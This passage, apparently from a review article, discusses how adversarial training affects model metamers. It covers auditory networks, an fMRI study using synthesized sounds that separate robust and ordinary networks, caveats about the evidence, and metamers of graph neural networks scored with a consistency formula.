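Adversarial training made the metamers of auditory networks more recognizable to human listeners, as it had for image networks and human viewers. Training with random perturbations of the same size again did not match this benefit. In both senses, other networks also recognized the metamers of adversarially trained networks better. Speech differs from photographs in that it unfolds over time, and the auditory networks start with a fixed model of the ear, while the image networks learn even their first filters. The shared pattern despite these differences suggests that adversarial training does not help only because of some peculiarity of photographs.

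Brain recordings provide further evidence about hearing. In *Universally Controversial Stimuli Reveal that Adversarial Robustness Improves DNN Prediction Accuracy*, Skrill, Feather and Norman-Haignere (2025) found that natural sounds could not separate their ordinary and robust auditory networks, because the two networks predicted nearly the same brain responses to these sounds. They therefore synthesized sounds for which the predictions would differ.

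For each fMRI voxel, let p be the ordinary network's predictions for the set of sounds and q the robust network's. The search changed the sounds to minimize

Σ over voxels { cov(p, q)² + ½ [ (var p − V)² + (var q − V)² ] }.

The first term pushes the covariance of the two sets of predictions towards zero, so they become unrelated. The other terms push each network's predictions to vary strongly from sound to sound, because small differences would be lost in scanner noise. The researchers set the target V to five times the variance for natural sounds. The formula treats both networks the same way, so it does not favour the robust one.

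Skrill and colleagues then played natural and synthesized sounds to six new people in a scanner. The two networks again predicted responses to the natural sounds about equally well. For the synthesized sounds, the robust network's predictions remained accurate throughout the auditory cortex, while the ordinary network's accuracy fell to nearly zero.

The earlier example of a voxel that responds only to a shows how natural sounds can hide such a difference. If the robust network computes a and the ordinary one computes a + b, their predictions are the same whenever b is 0, but not for these four synthesized sounds:

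| Sound (a, b) | Voxel's response | Robust network, a | Ordinary network, a + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| (−1, 2) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The robust network still predicts every response, while the ordinary network's predictions have a correlation of zero with the voxel.

The scanner experiment is the best evidence so far that the benefit for hearing extends beyond naming words, but it covers only one pair of networks and six people. It did not include a network trained on random perturbations, so it can't show that the perturbations had to be adversarial. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by the same three researchers as further evidence for human hearing.

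### Reasons for caution

All the networks in the two sets of metamer experiments on adversarial training were convolutional, and CochResNet50 shares its main design with ResNet50. Adversarial training may therefore correct a weakness of convolutional networks that other designs lack. Vision research offers only a hint of this. Reznik and colleagues tested networks on images designed to make other networks disagree. When they took confidence into account, two robust convolutional networks matched people better than two robust transformers did. But the comparison didn't include ordinary versions of the same four networks, so it can't show whether adversarial training helped the transformers less.

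The auditory networks also take an image-like input, a cochleagram, and their convolutions slide over its time and frequency axes as they would over the two dimensions of a photograph. But moving an object up in a photograph does not change what it is, while moving a speech pattern up in frequency changes the voice and can eventually change the vowel. Objects can also hide one another, whereas sounds add together. These differences make the auditory result more than a repetition of the visual one, but they do not show that the effect would appear in a network that learns directly from the waveform.

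The auditory evidence also comes from a small group of researchers. The same laboratory ran all the listening tests, and Feather is also an author of the brain study. Aleksander Mądry is an author of both the 2019 image paper and the 2023 metamer paper. The experiments therefore share networks, recordings and training methods, and a weakness in any of these would affect all the experiments, though this is no reason to distrust the results. For vision, Reznik and colleagues cite several other groups that used robust networks to alter pictures, with predictable effects on what people saw or on responses in monkeys' brains, but no comparable set of independent studies exists for sound.

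### Meaning, music and everyday sounds

Recognizing a word is only a small part of understanding speech. A network trained to name the middle word should answer "chased" for both "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog", and so should a listener in the metamer test. The network and the listener would both be right even if the sound no longer showed which animal chased the other. A metamer could also lose the intonation that turns a statement into a question without lowering either score.

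The evidence for music and environmental sounds is less direct. The listening experiments on adversarial training used no networks trained on either, and all the reference sounds were speech. Skrill and colleagues synthesized sounds that included tones, noise and speech-like sounds, so their result isn't limited to words. But they measured brain responses, which don't show whether a listener recognized a melody or heard a noise as rain. Liu and colleagues' work on robust music classifiers involved listeners but not metamers.

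Environmental sounds would be fairly easy to test, because people can name their sources. An experimenter could adversarially train a network to distinguish rain, footsteps and engines, then ask listeners to identify its metamers. Music would be harder to test, because although listeners can name an instrument or a familiar tune, they also hear a piece as tense or sad, and those judgments may have no single correct answer to compare with the network's.

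### Metamers without a human judge

Researchers can make metamers for networks that process neither images nor sounds. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* applied the method to six network architectures and five datasets. One dataset, Cora, consists of research papers linked by citations, with features that record which words each paper contains. The networks assign each paper to a subject area.

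In the main experiment, the researchers kept the links fixed, started from random features and matched the activations at the network's first stage. The remaining freedom can be counted as it was for coloured lights. If each item has d features and the activations respond to small changes in only r independent directions, the features can change slightly in the other d − r directions without affecting the activations.

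No one can look at thousands of linked word lists and see at once what they represent, so the researchers replaced human viewers with a formula. They calculated the cosine similarity s between the original and synthesized features, which is 1 when the two have the same proportions. They also calculated the share m of items that kept their label, and combined the two into a consistency score:

score = s × m + (1 − s) × (1 − m).

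For a standard graph network on Cora, s was 0.114 and m was 0.964, which gives a score of 0.14. The features had changed almost completely, but the network still assigned nearly every item to the same class.

Replacing the activation function, adding side paths and adversarial training all raised the scores, with adversarial training doing so most reliably. This resembles the results for images and sounds, but it is not evidence of more human-like perception. When every item keeps its label, m is 1 and the score is s, so the formula penalizes every large change in the features. Two papers on the same subject may share few words, and a network should still put them in the same class. The formula would penalize this useful invariance, even though a human judge could accept it.

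In the same paper, the researchers also retrained networks on each other's metamers for PubMed, another of the five datasets, and tested them on the original data. The retrained networks classified 71% to 78% of the items correctly, compared with 76% to 78% after training on the original features. The metamers must have kept much of the information the networks needed, even though their cosine similarity to the original features was well below 0.5.

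The researchers also tried changing the links while keeping the features fixed. The synthesized links remained almost identical to the originals by their measure, but only about 80% of the items kept their labels. They concluded that metamers of this kind do not exist for the two networks they tested. Failing to find such metamers doesn't prove that none exist, especially since links are either present or absent and so are harder to adjust by gradient descent than pixels or waveform values.
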